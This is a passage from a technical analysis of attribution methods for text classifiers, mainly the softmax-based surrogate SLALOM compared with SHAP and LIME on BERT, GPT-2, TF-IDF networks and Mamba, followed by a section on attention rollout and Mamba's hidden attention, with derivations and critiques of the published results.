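A transformer doesn't necessarily learn everything it can represent, though. Yehudai and colleagues trained transformers to count in sequences of 50 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 400. The error rose sharply as soon as the sequences exceeded 50 tokens. The case against additive explanations of real transformers therefore rests more on experiments than on the proof.

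### Ten words with known weights

The artificial texts on which Leemann and colleagues tested whether models learn an additive relation are random strings of ten words:

| Words | Weight | Probability of each word |
|---|---|---|
| the, we, movie, watch | 0 | 1/6 |
| good / ok | +0.6 / −0.6 | 1/15 |
| best / bad | +1.0 / −1.0 | 1/20 |
| perfect / worst | +1.5 / −1.5 | 1/20 |

Each text's length follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 15 and a maximum of 30. The weights of a text's words add up to its log odds, and a random draw with the corresponding probability decides whether the label is positive or negative. The models trained for five epochs of 5,000 texts each.

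The test texts consisted of "perfect" repeated a growing number of times. Feed-forward networks with two layers of ReLU units followed the rising line with some estimation error. BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 gave almost constant outputs, and extra layers made no difference. The outputs of one four-layer BERT model show the pattern:

| Text | Sum of the weights | BERT output |
|---|---|---|
| perfect | 1.5 | 2.5 |
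| perfect perfect | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| worst | −1.5 | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −3.0 | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 | 0.0 |

This explains why SHAP recovered the weight of 1.5 from the feed-forward network but not from BERT or GPT-2. SHAP values add up to the change in output from the empty text, and identical words get equal or nearly equal shares. If the output stays at 2.5 and the empty text scores zero, a single "perfect" gets 2.5, and each of five copies gets about 0.5. SHAP describes the transformer correctly here, since the transformer has not learned the weight.

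The experiment is a harsher test of the transformers than it appears. The chance that a ten-word training text consisted only of the word "perfect" was about one in ten trillion, so the test texts were unlike anything in training. The training texts also varied little in length. About 96% had between 10 and 20 words, so a model that ignored length would have lost little accuracy in training. The flat outputs show that these transformers did not learn to add, but they might have with a wider range of lengths or more training data.

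### Values and importances

SLALOM keeps the weighted average from softmax attention. Each word $t$ has a value score $v(t)$ and an importance score $s(t)$, and the predicted log odds of a text are

$$F=\sum_i \alpha_i\,v(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp(s(t_i))}{\sum_j \exp(s(t_j))}$$

A word's value is the log odds of a text that contains only that word. Its importance determines how much that value counts when the text contains other words. Adding the same constant to all importances doesn't change the surrogate's output, so Leemann and colleagues fix the sum of the importances, for example at zero.

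In one example, a film review, the word "the" has a positive value but a very low importance. By itself it pushes the prediction toward positive, but almost any other word outweighs it. An additive score would have to combine both facts in one number.

A transformer can represent any SLALOM exactly. One attention head is enough if each token's key encodes its importance and its value vector encodes its value score. This makes SLALOM a plausible surrogate for transformers, but a trained transformer can do many things that SLALOM cannot.

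Negation is one of them, because a weighted average always lies between its smallest and largest terms. In the earlier "never dull" example, "never" has log odds of −0.4 by itself and "dull" has −2.0, so SLALOM must give the pair a score between the two, but the classifier gives it +1.0. SPEX, the method from Kang and colleagues that scores groups of words, can handle the phrase with a term for the pair. SLALOM also ignores word order.

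SLALOM gives "perfect perfect" the same output as "perfect", so, like the transformer in the proof, it cannot represent an additive model. Leemann and colleagues say it would be a poor choice for explaining a model that has learned a linear relation.

### Recovering the scores

If a model is exactly a SLALOM, $2|V|-1$ runs are enough to recover all its scores, where $|V|$ is the number of distinct words. The only exception is a model whose output never changes.

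The first $|V|$ runs each use a one-word text, whose output is the word's value. The remaining $|V|-1$ runs use pairs. For a word $a$ and a reference word $b$ with a different value, the share of the weight that goes to $a$ is

$$g=\frac{F(a,b)-v(b)}{v(a)-v(b)}$$

and the difference in importance follows from it:

$$s(a)-s(b)=\ln\frac{g}{1-g}$$

(The published proof has the sign of this difference reversed, which does not affect the number of runs.)

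In a made-up model with three words, the one-word texts give "superb" a value of 2.0, "dull" −2.0 and "film" 0.2. "Superb dull" has log odds of 1.0, so the share of "superb" is $(1.0+2.0)/4.0=0.75$, and its importance exceeds that of "dull" by $\ln 3\approx1.10$. "Superb film" has log odds of 1.82, so the share of "film" is 0.1 and its importance is 2.20 below that of "superb". If the importances must sum to zero, they are 1.10 for "superb", 0 for "dull" and −1.10 for "film". These five runs determine all the scores, which then predict the log odds of any text made of these words, such as 0.94 for "superb dull film".

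Real networks are never exactly SLALOMs, and when two words have nearly the same value, the formula for $g$ divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies every small deviation. Leemann and colleagues therefore offer two procedures that fit the scores to many more outputs than the minimum.

**SLALOM-eff** draws random pairs of words from the text, 5,000 by default, and runs the model on each pair. It then adjusts all values and importances by gradient descent until the predicted outputs match the real ones as closely as possible. This is the faster procedure because two-token inputs take little compute. But it never runs the model on the full text, so the scores apply to that text only if its words combine there as they do in pairs.

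**SLALOM-fidel** deletes up to five random tokens from the full text and fits the scores to the model's outputs on the shortened versions. It alternates between holding the importances fixed, which makes SLALOM linear in the values so that ordinary least squares can find the best values, and holding the values fixed while a second optimization finds better importances.

With 5,000 samples on the six-layer BERT-type classifier from the earlier timings, SLALOM-eff took 2.03 seconds per explanation, about half as long as LIME, and SLALOM-fidel took 3.77 seconds, slightly less than LIME. Fewer samples may be enough. In a separate deletion test, SLALOM scored 0.924 with 500 samples and 0.939 with 5,000, while SHAP scored 0.914 with its automatic sample size.

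### Turning two scores into one

Deletion and insertion tests need a single ranking of the words. Leemann and colleagues obtain one by giving each word a presence $\lambda_i$, which is 1 for a word in the text and 0 for a deleted word:

$$F(\lambda)=\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i\exp(s_i)\,v_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i\exp(s_i)}$$

The derivative with respect to $\lambda_i$ shows how the output responds when word $i$ fades slightly. With all words present it is

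$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial\lambda_i}=\alpha_i\,(v_i-F)$$

They derive this expression correctly but then state that it is proportional to $v_i\exp(s_i)$, which they call the linearized score. They justify this by noting that $F$ is the same for every word. But $F$ is subtracted from $v_i$, not multiplied by it, so the proportionality holds only when $F$ is zero.

The two expressions can rank words in opposite orders. Consider a text of two words whose output is $F=(1\times1+3\times0.9)/4=0.925$:

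| Word | $v$ | $\exp(s)$ | $v\exp(s)$ | $\alpha(v-F)$ | Output without the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | +0.019 | 0.900 |
| B | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 | −0.019 | 1.000 |

The linearized score ranks B first by a wide margin, but removing B raises the output from 0.925 to 1. B is a positive word and has most of the weight, but it is less positive than the text as a whole. The same can happen with any mildly positive word in a strongly positive review.

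The exact derivative has an awkward side as well. Its values always sum to zero over a text, because scaling all the presences by the same factor leaves a weighted average unchanged. In "perfect perfect" both words score zero. That is the right answer to the question of what happens when one copy disappears, but it is no help to a reader who wants to know why the review counts as positive. The linearized score is better for that purpose, provided nobody reads it as the effect of a deletion. For that effect, the fitted scores give

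$$F-F_{\text{without }i}=\frac{\alpha_i\,(v_i-F)}{1-\alpha_i}$$

with no further runs of the model.

### Results on BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2

Leemann and colleagues first fitted surrogates to the transformers they had trained on the ten-word data. They used 10,000 new texts from the same distribution, and each surrogate had to describe all the texts with one set of scores. The table gives the mean squared error in log odds.

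| Model | Linear surrogate | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, 2 layers | 0.284 | 0.099 |
| BERT, 12 layers | 0.446 | 0.188 |
| DistilBERT, 2 layers | 0.326 | 0.168 |
| GPT-2, 2 layers | 0.248 | 0.222 |
| GPT-2, 12 layers | 0.257 | 0.203 |

SLALOM did best in every comparison, clearly on the BERT-type models and narrowly on GPT-2. A surrogate with a separate weight for every word at every position did worse than the linear surrogate, even though the linear surrogate is a special case of it. The cause must be the fitting procedure, which had to estimate 300 coefficients under a penalty.

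The linear errors are small in absolute terms. The true log odds of these texts have a variance of about 5.6, so if the models' outputs vary even roughly as much, a linear surrogate with an error of 0.25 captures most of the variation. This is hard to reconcile with the statement by Leemann and colleagues that additive explanations of transformers "cannot possess high fidelity". Their proof shows that no single set of weights is exact for texts of every length. LIME and SHAP only approximate the model near a single text, and they fit new weights for each text. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which estimates one coefficient per source, describes surrogate models as an effective way to predict the effect of removing parts of a language model's input.

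Another experiment trained transformers on data generated by a SLALOM with up to 200 words. Surrogates fitted to these transformers recovered the original scores with a mean squared error below 0.02. The transformers thus learned a SLALOM relation far better than an additive one, but they also had 400,000 training examples (counting repetitions), compared with 25,000 for the ten-word data.

In the fidelity test on real reviews, which deleted up to ten tokens, SLALOM-fidel's error was up to 70% lower than that of the next-best method, layer-wise relevance propagation. SHAP, LIME and relevance propagation performed about equally, which Leemann and colleagues interpret as a possible limit on how well linear explanations can perform.

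SLALOM-fidel's advantage over LIME may also come from its training samples. It learns from texts with up to five deletions, which closely resemble the test texts, whereas LIME's samples usually lack far more words. The comparison does not include a linear model fitted to the same small deletions, so it cannot separate the benefit of the softmax from the benefit of suitable samples. The benefit of the samples may be large, because SLALOM itself is almost linear when few words are removed. For example, removing ten of 200 equally important words shrinks the denominator of the softmax by only 5%.

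In tests that depend only on ranking, the advantage disappears. The table shows AOPC scores averaged over the three models, with linearized scores for SLALOM. High is good for deletion and low is good for insertion. (A caption in the paper's main text wrongly calls the insertion scores for film reviews deletion scores.)

| Method | Deletion, film reviews | Insertion, film reviews | Deletion, restaurant reviews |
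|---|---|---|---|
| SLALOM-fidel | 0.866 | 0.032 | 0.687 |
| SLALOM-eff | 0.852 | 0.049 | 0.801 |
| SHAP | 0.868 | 0.032 | 0.854 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.850 | 0.041 | 0.788 |
| LIME | 0.731 | 0.094 | 0.663 |

SHAP matches SLALOM-fidel on film reviews and outperforms both versions of SLALOM on restaurant reviews. SLALOM-fidel drops sharply on the restaurant reviews, perhaps because the deletion test continues until the text is empty, far beyond the five deletions used to compute its scores. The models were small. The film-review classifiers had two layers and were trained on 5,000 reviews, and GPT-2 reached only 74% accuracy.

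Importances add little to the ranking of words. On film reviews, ranking words by value alone gave deletion scores of 0.857 for SLALOM-fidel and 0.851 for SLALOM-eff, almost the same as ranking them by the linearized scores. Values also correlated much more strongly than importances with a simple word-count classifier (rank correlations of 0.64 and 0.34).

Leemann and colleagues think importances are useful for predicting which words people consider relevant. On restaurant reviews, they measured how often a word that human annotators had marked scored higher than an unmarked one, where 0.5 is chance. Importances averaged 0.724, barely above the 0.716 for values, and values did better on DistilBERT. Relevance propagation beat both on all three models.

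The pair of scores may be more useful for finding faults in a classifier. In a case study, Leemann and colleagues computed SLALOM scores for the roughly 1,200 tokens in 15 film reviews and kept those with an importance above 2. The tokens with strongly negative values included "somehow", "anyway" and "surprised", which are not negative words in themselves. The researchers then used some of these words in four small edits to a positive review, and BERT classified it as negative although its content was essentially the same.

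## The softmax surrogate on a TF-IDF network and on Mamba

SLALOM needs only a model's outputs, so it also runs on models without softmax attention. Leemann and colleagues tried it on a TF-IDF network that classifies film reviews and a Mamba model that classifies restaurant reviews. They used deletion and insertion tests to evaluate SLALOM's scores for the TF-IDF network, but compared its scores for Mamba with words that people had marked, so the two results can't be compared directly.

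### Film reviews and a TF-IDF network

The TF-IDF network has three feed-forward layers. Leemann and colleagues explained its predictions with SLALOM-eff, the version that learns only from two-word texts, and ranked the words by their linearized scores. The table gives the areas over the perturbation curve with their standard errors.

| Method | Deletion (higher is better) | Insertion (lower is better) |
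|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.8022 ± 0.026 | 0.0120 ± 0.005 |
| LIME | 0.9481 ± 0.005 | 0.0053 ± 0.003 |
| SLALOM-eff | 0.9601 ± 0.004 | 0.0039 ± 0.001 |

Leemann and colleagues conclude that SLALOM outperforms LIME and SHAP on this network. The deletion scores support this for SHAP, where the gap of 0.158 is six times its standard error if we treat the scores as independent. SLALOM's lead over LIME is much less certain. It is 0.012 in the deletion test (1.9 standard errors) and 0.0014 in the insertion test (less than half a standard error). Comparing the methods review by review might give a clearer answer, but the paper has only the averages. There was also little room for a lead, since a deletion score measured on probabilities cannot exceed 1.

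The largest gap in the table is between LIME and SHAP, whose deletion scores differ by 0.146, twelve times the difference between LIME and SLALOM. Both LIME and SHAP fit additive models, so softmax doesn't explain the gap. On GPT-2 the order was reversed, with SHAP far ahead of LIME. The choice of altered texts and the fitting method seem to matter more here than the form of the surrogate.

SLALOM-eff never ran the network on a whole review, but its ranking held up when Leemann and colleagues deleted words from whole reviews. Words that strongly moved the output in pairs must therefore have done so in long texts too. One would expect this from a nearly additive network, where words act mostly independently of each other, but SLALOM cannot represent an additive model.

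### A correct ranking from the wrong formula

Leemann and colleagues do not work out what SLALOM-eff returns for an additive model, but the calculation is short. Suppose that each word has a weight $w$ and that the log odds of a text are the sum of its weights. The log odds of a two-word text are then $w_a+w_b$. SLALOM matches every such text exactly if all words have the same importance and each value is twice the weight:

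$$\frac{v_a+v_b}{2}=\frac{2w_a+2w_b}{2}=w_a+w_b$$

The fitting error is zero, so the user cannot tell from the fit that the formula is wrong. The ranking is also perfect, because with equal importances the linearized scores are proportional to the weights, and no other order of deletion lowers an additive model's output faster.

The trouble starts with longer texts, because SLALOM averages where the model adds. For $n$ words it predicts

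$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}2w_i=\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i$$

and the true output is $n/2$ times as large. Take an additive model with four words: "perfect" with a weight of 1.5, "good" with 0.6, "bad" with −1.0 and "movie" with 0. Their values come out as 3.0, 1.2, −2.0 and 0. The true log odds of a text with all four words are 1.1, and SLALOM predicts $2.2/4=0.55$. Its predictions for the removal of a single word are also off:

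| Word removed | True change in log odds | Change predicted by SLALOM |
|---|---|---|
| perfect | −1.50 | −0.82 |
| good | −0.60 | −0.22 |
| movie | 0.00 | +0.18 |
| bad | +1.00 | +0.85 |

The surrogate ranks the four words correctly but gets the sizes of their effects wrong. It even gives "movie" an effect that the word does not have, because removing a word from a weighted average shifts weight to the others.

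In a 200-word review, the factor is 100. If the true log odds are 3.0, which corresponds to a 95% probability of a positive review, SLALOM-eff predicts 0.03, or 51%. A deletion test cannot detect this error because it considers only the ranking, as Leemann and colleagues note. They still label the results for the TF-IDF network as fidelity metrics, but they ran their actual fidelity test on the transformers.

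SLALOM-fidel, which is fitted to lightly shortened copies of the full text, would do better in such a test. With equal importances, it can match a 200-word review by setting each value to 200 times the word's weight, and after five deletions its prediction is only 2.6% too high. But its values then no longer give the log odds of a text that contains only that word, as they should. For "perfect", those log odds are 1.5, while SLALOM-eff returns 3 and SLALOM-fidel returns about 300. For a model that really is a SLALOM, both procedures would return the same value.

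If the TF-IDF network is nearly linear, that would also explain LIME's good result on it. For a linear model, LIME gives each word a score roughly proportional to the word's coefficient times its TF-IDF entry. Mardaoui and Garreau put the constant of proportionality at about 1.36 for the default settings. Because the constant is the same for every word, LIME also ranks the words correctly. An additive surrogate and a softmax surrogate would therefore both get good deletion scores on a nearly linear network, and the test could not show which of them describes the network.

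### When the TF-IDF vector has a fixed length

All of this assumes that repeated and additional words make the TF-IDF vector longer. Many programs prevent that. For example, `TfidfVectorizer` in the machine-learning library scikit-learn by default scales every vector to the same length, so that the squares of its entries sum to one. Scaling changes what the experiment tests, but Leemann and colleagues do not state whether they scaled their vectors.

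Without scaling, a text that consists of "perfect" three times has an entry three times as large as a text with a single "perfect". A linear network then gives it three times the log odds (ignoring any offset), and the factor of $n/2$ applies in full.

With scaling, both texts have the same vector, with a 1 in the entry for "perfect" and zeros elsewhere, so the network gives them the same output whatever layers follow. Like a transformer without position information, it is insensitive to the repetition, even though it has no attention.

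In mixed texts, scaling puts the network somewhere between adding and averaging. For $n$ different words that are equally rare, each entry is $1/\sqrt n$, and a linear network outputs

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i$$

where $w_i$ is now the network's coefficient for word $i$. Fitted to pairs of different words, SLALOM-eff gives every word the value $\sqrt2\,w_i$. (A pair that repeats one word doesn't fit this pattern, but such pairs are rare when the words come from a long review.) For $n$ words, the true output is then $\sqrt{n/2}$ times the prediction. The four-word example has true log odds of 0.55 and a prediction of 0.39. For 200 words the factor is 10 instead of 100, so the prediction is still poor, but much less so.

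scikit-learn also offers a scaling that makes the absolute values of the entries sum to one. With that option the match becomes exact. The entry for a word is its count times its rarity weight, divided by the sum of these products over the text. A linear classifier on these entries is a SLALOM in which a word's value is its coefficient (plus the offset, if there is one) and its importance is the logarithm of its rarity weight. So a model with no attention at all can satisfy SLALOM's assumptions perfectly, while the same classifier without scaling violates them.

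The conclusion from the TF-IDF experiment therefore depends on how Leemann and colleagues scaled the vectors. If they left them unscaled, SLALOM ranked words well on a network whose response to length it cannot represent. If they used unit length, the network already shared one of the main properties of softmax attention, so SLALOM's success is weaker evidence that it carries over to other kinds of models. In both cases, these calculations ignore the non-linear effects of the hidden layers.

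### How the models respond to a repeated word

A text made of one word repeated $k$ times separates adding from averaging. It also shows where a recurrent model such as Mamba stands between them. In the simplest recurrence, the state keeps a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of its old content at each step and adds the new input, which is always 1 here:

$$h_k=\lambda h_{k-1}+1=\frac{1-\lambda^k}{1-\lambda}$$

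With $\lambda=0.9$, the state goes 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, approaching 10. The table compares this with an additive model and with softmax averaging, each scaled to give 1 for a single word.

| Copies of the word | Additive model | Softmax averaging | Recurrence, decay 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.71 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 4.10 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 6.51 |
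| 20 | 20 | 1 | 8.78 |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 9.95 |

The recurrence is close to the additive model for two or three copies, but beyond about 20, further copies hardly change its output. If SLALOM-eff learned from the two-word text, it would predict 1.9 for every length. The true output would exceed that prediction by a factor of at most 5.3, whereas the factor would have no upper limit if the true model were additive.

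The decay determines which of the other two models the recurrence resembles. At $\lambda=0.999$, a hundred copies give 95.2, close to the 100 that adding would give. At $\lambda=0.1$, the sequence is 1, 1.1, 1.11, which is nearly flat.

Mamba computes its decay from the input, so different words can fall at different ends of this range within one model. In the simplified form of its recurrence, $h_t=(1-g_t)h_{t-1}+g_tx_t$, every copy of a word has the same $g$, and after $k$ copies the state is

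$$h_k=\bigl(1-(1-g)^k\bigr)\,x$$

The first three copies of a word bring the state to 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999 of its limit when $g=0.9$, much like softmax averaging, but to 0.010, 0.020 and 0.030 when $g=0.01$, much like an additive model. The same mechanism can preserve a count across a longer text, because filler words with $g$ near zero barely change the state.

A coordinate of the state can count without limit only if its decay is exactly 1. Mamba's decay is $\exp(\Delta_tA)$ with a positive step size $\Delta_t$ and a negative $A$, so it always stays below 1. When $\Delta_t$ and $A$ are constant, the decay is a constant $\lambda$, and adding one more copy to $k$ copies changes the state by $\lambda^k$ times the effect of the first copy. This change shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows, until rounding erases it. Mamba can still approximate a count up to any chosen length if it learns a decay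 close enough to 1. In theory, then, Mamba cannot be a perfect additive model for texts of unlimited length, but this matters little for a 200-word review.

A full Mamba model departs from this curve in other ways. Its short convolution mixes each token with the few before it, so the recurrence receives slightly different inputs for the first copies of a word than for later ones. In deeper layers, the copies also have different vectors because the layers below have accumulated different amounts at each copy. The step size can then change from copy to copy, and the output may not level off smoothly.

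Normalization flattens the response further. Mamba models rescale the vector that enters each block to a standard size. Suppose a block receives the vector $(1, c)$, where the 1 comes from the word's embedding and $c$ is the recurrence's output from the table. Scaled to unit length, the second entry is 0.71 for one copy, 0.88 for two, 0.94 for three and 0.995 at the limit. Even a perfect count would flatten. The ratio of the two entries still preserves the count, so a later layer could recover it by division, as in the construction with BERT's start token. Experiments would have to show whether a trained Mamba model learns to do this, and Leemann and colleagues did not run their repeated-word test on Mamba.

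### Mamba, BLOOM and the words people mark

To test SLALOM on Mamba, they added a classification head to a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and to BLOOM, a transformer with 7.1 billion, and trained both on Yelp restaurant reviews. They then measured how well the SLALOM scores agreed with the same human annotations they had used for the small transformers. A word counted as marked only if the annotators agreed on it, and then so did all of its tokens.

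The table shows how often a marked token scored higher than an unmarked one, where 0.5 is chance. Because the human marks have no sign, Leemann and colleagues used the absolute size of the value scores and linearized scores.

| Model | Value | Importance | Linearized |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 (average) | 0.716 | 0.724 | 0.724 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.739 ± 0.02 | 0.712 ± 0.03 | 0.740 ± 0.02 |
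| Mamba-2.8B | 0.615 ± 0.03 | 0.437 ± 0.03 | 0.535 ± 0.03 |

BLOOM matches the small transformers, so model size alone does not explain Mamba's lower scores. The drop is larger than the "slight reduction in quality" that Leemann and colleagues describe. Mamba's value scores exceed chance by 0.115, less than half of BLOOM's 0.239. Its linearized scores are barely distinguishable from chance, and its importances are about two standard errors below chance.

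An earlier version of the paper gave quite different numbers for Mamba: 0.69 for values, 0.32 for importances and 0.70 for linearized scores. The linearized scores fell to 0.535 in the later version, a change far larger than the standard errors, and Leemann and colleagues do not comment on it. Both versions suggest that value scores and linearized scores may be more reliable for large non-transformer models, but the later numbers support this only for the values. The importances are below chance in both versions.

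This pattern fits SLALOM's split into value and importance scores. Any text classifier gives an output for a one-word text, so a value score makes sense for any architecture. The importance score, which failed on Mamba, is the part of SLALOM that comes from softmax. The linearized score multiplies the value by the exponential of the importance, so misleading importances distort it too.

Word order may be one cause. SLALOM gives each word a single importance, regardless of position. In Mamba's simplified recurrence, the later word determines how much of the earlier one survives. Suppose "superb" has $g=0.9$ and "film" has $g=0.5$. After "superb film", the state contains "superb" with a weight of $0.5\times0.9=0.45$ and "film" with 0.5. After "film superb", the weights are 0.9 for "superb" and $0.1\times0.5=0.05$ for "film". The share of "superb" in the total is therefore 47% in the first order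 and 95% in the second. To match these shares, SLALOM would need an importance for "superb" that is 0.1 below that of "film" in the first order and 2.9 above it in the second. A fit to random pairs lands somewhere between these values. This would make the importances unreliable, but by itself it would push their agreement with people towards 0.5, not below it.

Leemann and colleagues give no LIME or SHAP results for Mamba, so it is hard to say how much of the drop is due to SLALOM. On the three small transformers, LIME and SHAP both average 0.713 in this test, almost the same as SLALOM. If LIME also scored about 0.6 on Mamba, the drop would probably be because Mamba relies on different words than people do, or because this classifier had learned the task badly. If LIME scored 0.7, the softmax formula would be the more likely cause.

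Agreement with people is also a poor substitute for a test on the model. The annotators marked the words that mattered to them and knew nothing about the classifier. In their case study, Leemann and colleagues found that BERT treats "somehow" and "anyway" as strongly negative. An accurate explanation of this behavior scores lower when people leave those words unmarked, while an explanation that only highlights emotional adjectives could score well on any model. A deletion test on Mamba would have been more informative and would have allowed a direct comparison with the TF-IDF network.

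### Expressivity or attention-like behaviour

In the appendix on the TF-IDF network, Leemann and colleagues write that SLALOM also succeeds there "due to its general expressivity", meaning the range of functions it can represent. In their discussion, however, they recommend SLALOM "only when the model is known to have attention-like non-linearities" and call it unsuitable for models that capture a linear relationship.

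The result in the appendix and the recommendation are compatible because they concern different uses. The TF-IDF experiment shows that SLALOM can rank the words of a text for a model without attention. The recommendation matters for users who want more than a ranking, such as predictions of what happens when words are removed, or values and importances with a stable meaning.

However, expressivity probably doesn't explain the result. SLALOM can't represent a simple sum of word weights, yet it ranks the words of such a model perfectly with all importances equal. It then uses one free number per word, as a linear surrogate does. The second number, which is supposed to make SLALOM more expressive, contributes nothing.

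The recommendation has better support, but mostly from theory. Leemann and colleagues justify it partly by saying that their results indicate the highest performance on attention-like models. The deletion scores on film reviews do not show this, since SLALOM-eff scored 0.960 on the TF-IDF network and at most 0.886 on the three transformers. Such scores are also hard to compare across models, because any good ranking scores high on a confident classifier that a few deletions can overturn. The only other evidence from their results is the weak agreement with people on Mamba, which comes from a test without baselines.

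"Attention-like" is also ambiguous. SLALOM assumes that a text's output is a weighted average of its words' outputs, and the name of an architecture is only a rough guide to whether that holds. A linear classifier on TF-IDF entries that sum to one meets SLALOM's assumptions exactly, while a transformer with an extra term in the denominator of its softmax departs from them. Mamba has a matrix of token-to-token weights, but they need not sum to one.

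Leemann and colleagues advise caution with models of unknown type, but they also applied SLALOM-eff to OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and a smaller GPT-4o model through the company's API. They asked the models to label film reviews with 0 or 1, computed scores from the probabilities of the two answers and fitted the surrogate to 500 samples. They produced highlighted reviews but did not measure the quality of the highlighting, and they stress that they can offer no guarantees without knowing how the models are built.

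## Attention matrices computed from Mamba's recurrence

With access to a model's weights, one can examine directly how its layers mix tokens, whereas SLALOM infers this from the model's outputs. For transformers, attribution methods can use the attention weights. For Mamba, the same methods can use its hidden attention, the token-to-token weights contained in its recurrence.

### From attention weights to attribution scores

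The weights of a single attention layer reveal little about the input words, because above the first layer each position already holds a mixture of several tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace these mixtures back to the input. For each layer, average the attention matrix over the heads to get $W$ and compute

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

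The identity matrix $I$ represents the part of each vector that bypasses attention. Multiplying these matrices across all layers gives a matrix with one row per position, and the row for the position from which the model predicts contains the scores.

In a two-token text, the second token of a GPT-type model might give 0.6 of its attention to the first token and 0.4 to itself in every layer. Its row of $A$ is then (0.3, 0.7). Its scores for the first and second tokens are 0.51 and 0.49 after two layers, and 0.986 and 0.014 after twelve. The first token's share grows with every layer because that token can attend only to itself. Abnar and Zuidema warn about this bias towards early tokens and recommend correcting for the number of tokens that each position can attend to. Mamba language models also run from left to right, so the warning is relevant to them too.

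Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb was singular or plural. Leave-one-out scores, computed by replacing each word in turn with an "unknown" token, had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the last layer's raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. On a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, they compared both methods with gradients instead, and the correlations were close to zero (0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout).

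Rollout leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly treats it as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the hidden states actually change. It also returns the same scores whichever class one asks about. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, criticize it for this and for mixing evidence in favour of a class with evidence against it. Their gradient-weighted version uses a different matrix for each layer:

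$$\bar A = I + \mathbb{E}_h\bigl[(\nabla A_h \odot R_h)^+\bigr]$$

Here $\nabla A_h$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights of head $h$, and $R_h$ contains relevance scores from a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, the plus sign sets negative entries to zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over heads. The last step again multiplies the layers' matrices together.

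### Whether attention explains predictions

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top. On film reviews, the attention weights had a rank correlation of only about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leave-one-out scores. When Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights of trained models, they often found very different weights that gave almost the same prediction. In one negative review, the model gave most weight to "waste", but the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01 when the weights favoured "was" instead. They therefore argue that highlighting "waste" as the reason for the prediction is misleading.

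Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reply that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights that someone swaps in by hand for each text don't belong to any trained model. They also hold that an explanation need not be the only possible one. In one test, they passed the recurrent model's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.905 with the learned weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with adversarial weights, which came from a model trained to give similar predictions but different attention. On a medical task, however, the adversarial weights did as well as the learned ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter find the weak correlations convincing, and they add that attention explains nothing in tasks where equal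 weights work as well.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the premise of the debate by asking why researchers would use attention to find out which tokens mattered when other methods were designed for that purpose.

When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, attention's correlation with gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. This is probably because the vector at the position of "superb" in a recurrent network also contains information from other words, so a weight on that position isn't a weight on the word alone. Mamba has the same problem, since its convolution mixes neighbouring tokens before the recurrence and every layer above the first receives vectors that are already mixed. The exact numbers may not apply to Mamba, because both papers tested one attention layer on top of a recurrent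 network, not a deep stack of layers.

### Unrolling the recurrence

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, obtain Mamba's token-to-token weights by writing out the recurrence $h_t=A_th_{t-1}+B_tx_t$, $y_t=C_th_t$ from an initial state of zero:

$$h_1=B_1x_1,\qquad h_2=A_2B_1x_1+B_2x_2,\qquad h_3=A_3A_2B_1x_1+A_3B_2x_2+B_3x_3$$

The third output is $C_3h_3$, a weighted sum of the three inputs. In general, the weight of token $j$ on token $i$ is

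$$\tilde\alpha_{ij}=C_i\Bigl(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i}A_k\Bigr)B_j\qquad (j\le i)$$

and later tokens have a weight of zero. With a constant decay of $A=0.5$ and $B=C=1$, three tokens give the matrix

$$\tilde\alpha=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&1&0\\0.25&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If the second token resets the state, so that $A_2=0$, the last row becomes (0, 0.5, 1). The first token's weight drops to 0, but the second token's weight is still 0.5, which doesn't reflect that the second token caused the drop. In a real Mamba model, the decay can come close to zero but not reach it.

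This can give a token the wrong sign. If the inputs are 2, 1 and 1, the output after the reset is $0\times2+0.5\times1+1\times1=1.5$, and the second token contributes +0.5. If that token were deleted, half of the first input would remain and the output would be $0.5\times2+1=2$. So deleting a token with a positive contribution raises the output. The hidden matrix is exact for the given input, but it treats $A$, $B$ and $C$ as constants even though they depend on the tokens.

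Ali and colleagues show that each weight is approximately a product of three terms, one from token $i$, one from token $j$ and one from the decay between them. The first two resemble a query and a key. Softmax attention has no counterpart to the third, and they argue that it lets one Mamba channel do things that one attention head cannot, such as count consecutive ones. The recurrence in their proof is $h_t=h_{t-1}+x_t$, which never resets and returns 2 instead of 1 for the sequence 1, 0, 1. Multiplying $h_{t-1}$ by $A_t=x_t$ would fix this. They also claim that a Mamba channel can express anything an attention head can, but they prove this only for attention without softmax.

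### Adapting the transformer methods

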